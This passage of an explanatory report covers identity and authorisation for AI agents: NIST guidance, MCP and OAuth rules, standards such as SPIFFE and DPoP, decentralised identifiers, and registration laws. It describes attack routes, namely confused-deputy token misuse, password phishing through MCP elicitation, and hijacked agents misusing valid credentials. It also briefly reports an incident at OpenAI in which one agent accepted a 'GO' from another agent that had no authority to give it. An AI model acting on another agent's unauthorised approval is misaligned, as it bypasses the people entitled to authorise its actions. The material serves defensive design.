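*Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post by two of the concept paper's authors, gives an early view of what such a design should avoid. It draws on the comments to describe five common mistakes. Companies let agents use people's passwords, give agents credentials that last too long, grant them overly broad access, run them under an employee's account on the employee's own computer, and rely too heavily on human approval. If the firm's payments agent logged in as the finance director, the bank's records would attribute the agent's payments to the director.

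On human approval, the post compares the prompt fatigue that South and colleagues warned about to attacks in which someone sends repeated login requests to a person's phone until the person gives in and approves one. The comparison is reasonable, but a company can't use it to work out how many requests are too many. The post mentions approved "flight plans" as one possible remedy, which would let a person agree to a whole course of action instead of approving each step.

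### Protocols and internet standards

Some of the standards already exist, so a company does not have to wait for NIST. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorises access mainly through OAuth and follows the draft of OAuth 2.1, according to Booth and colleagues. The November 2025 version, current when they wrote, left authorisation optional. A server that used it had to reject tokens issued for other services and could not pass an agent's token on to another service. The second rule prevents one kind of confused deputy problem, in which a tool server uses a token it received for one purpose to gain access somewhere else.

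MCP also lets a tool's server ask the user for more information during a task, a feature called elicitation. An attacker could use this to obtain a password. NIST notes that the protocol warns against using elicitation for sensitive information. A warning won't stop a hostile server, so the software that shows the request to the user has to enforce the rule.

Several other standards and drafts cover problems that arose earlier with the firm's agents.

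| Standard or draft | What it does | Use in the firm |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program a cryptographic identity | The payments agent can prove which program it is |
| DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession) | Ties a token to a key that the holder must prove it has | A thief who copies only the token can't use it |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Lets a program ask for detailed permissions | The agent asks to make one payment, not to "make payments" |
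| Transaction Tokens | Carries details of the original authorisation along a chain of programs | A service further down the chain can see what the coordinator was allowed to do |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across many systems | Retiring the old invoice reader can also close its mailbox account |

Two more drafts extend these methods beyond a single system. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) covers how to identify programs that work across several systems. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant builds on OAuth to let a company's login service vouch for access to another application. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents visiting websites use Web Bot Auth to identify themselves in each request, even where websites don't yet require it.

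These standards mostly help against stolen credentials, excessive permissions and forgotten agents. None of them stops a hijacked agent from misusing its own valid credentials. The tests of permission systems support narrow, short-lived tokens in general, but they did not compare these standards with one another.

Consumers' agents are harder to deal with. NIST acknowledges that a business has little or no control over a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell it from the customer if the two share a password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but the work is at an early stage.

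### Adapting old standards or building new ones

NIST's post argues that agents should build on the identity systems companies already use. It treats most of the trouble with agents as old problems, such as shared passwords and excessive access, recurring at greater speed and scale. The practical case for this approach is strong, because a company's bank, mailbox and document store already accept ordinary logins and OAuth tokens, and could not all switch to something new at once.

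Some respondents want NIST to include decentralised identifiers, which need no central authority. In *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, Astral (2026) called the focus on company systems "well-founded" but asked NIST to add these identifiers and the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. SpruceID, which sells identity software, proposed turning permissions into signed documents that different systems could verify independently. An agent that needed more access would send a self-contained request to a person or to another authorised agent. Letting agents approve such requests needs care, because at OpenAI one agent accepted a "GO" from another that had no authority to give it.

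A commenter from Hushmesh, a company with its own design for digital identity, raised a more radical objection in response to NIST's post, arguing that anyone who accepts an agent's credential must also trust the staff, servers and key management of the organisation that issued it. These dependencies accumulate when agents from several organisations work together. Hushmesh wants a new system in which others could verify each dependency. SpruceID and Hushmesh both have a commercial interest in the answer, but the point about hidden dependencies is sound. Laws and colleagues showed how much damage a corrupt registry can do to people who trust it.

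Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different settings in mind. Decentralised identifiers would add little inside a firm, where one organisation already has the authority to name its agents and revoke their access. There may be no authority that both a firm and an outside party accept, and NIST has left that case out of its first project.

Decentralised identifiers would not fully solve the problem there either, because somebody still has to vouch for their owners. Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards mature but find no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents. They compare this gap with the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. They suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to issue credentials for agents.

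Decentralised systems also have no reliable way to revoke a credential, because no central service stays in touch with everyone who might check it. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months. A central service can announce revocations faster, but everyone then depends on its operator to be honest and keep it available.

The firm could reasonably use both, managing its own agents with its existing login system and accepting decentralised identifiers from suppliers it has checked. Nobody appears to have compared how well the two approaches resist attack, so for now the choice depends on judgement and on what the firm's bank and suppliers support.

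Another reader commented that, under either approach, work can drift from what the owner authorised even when every agent in the chain has a valid identity and every step has permission. Identity standards can make this drift easier to investigate by providing a record of who took each step. To prevent it, a company also needs rules about the purpose and exact values of an action, which are much harder to standardise.

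### Who has to register

There seems to be no general legal duty to register individual agents, though the evidence is indirect. Reid and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that a significant share of agents in open environments have no verifiable identity, and that no participant can compel them to get one. But their report excludes questions of law, and a country could have a narrower duty for certain agents or services.

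China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and 2023 rules on generative AI require some providers, chiefly those whose services could sway public opinion, to file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. A filing covers the provider's algorithm and service, not each agent that people later build with it. The rules predate the wide use of agents, so they don't settle whether China will require agents themselves to be registered. The registry that researchers at the China Internet Network Information Center helped design is a prototype, and nobody is required to use it.

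New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for the companies that are large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The firm develops no such models, so it would not have to register. Its supplier would not have to either, but the company that made the model inside their agents might.

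Registering developers gives a regulator a short list of companies to supervise and a contact after a serious incident. It does little to help a victim find out where an attack came from, since one developer's models may run inside millions of agents that belong to other people. A register of agents could help victims do this if services enforced it, but the law would also have to deal with agents abroad.

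Someone can be responsible for an agent even if there is no register. Reid and colleagues note that the law currently traces harm to a person or organisation that has obligations and from which a victim can seek a remedy. This is difficult if the victim can't identify the agent's owner, and harder still if the agent has outlived its owner or somebody set it up to act for itself. Reid and colleagues leave lawmakers to decide how to treat such agents.
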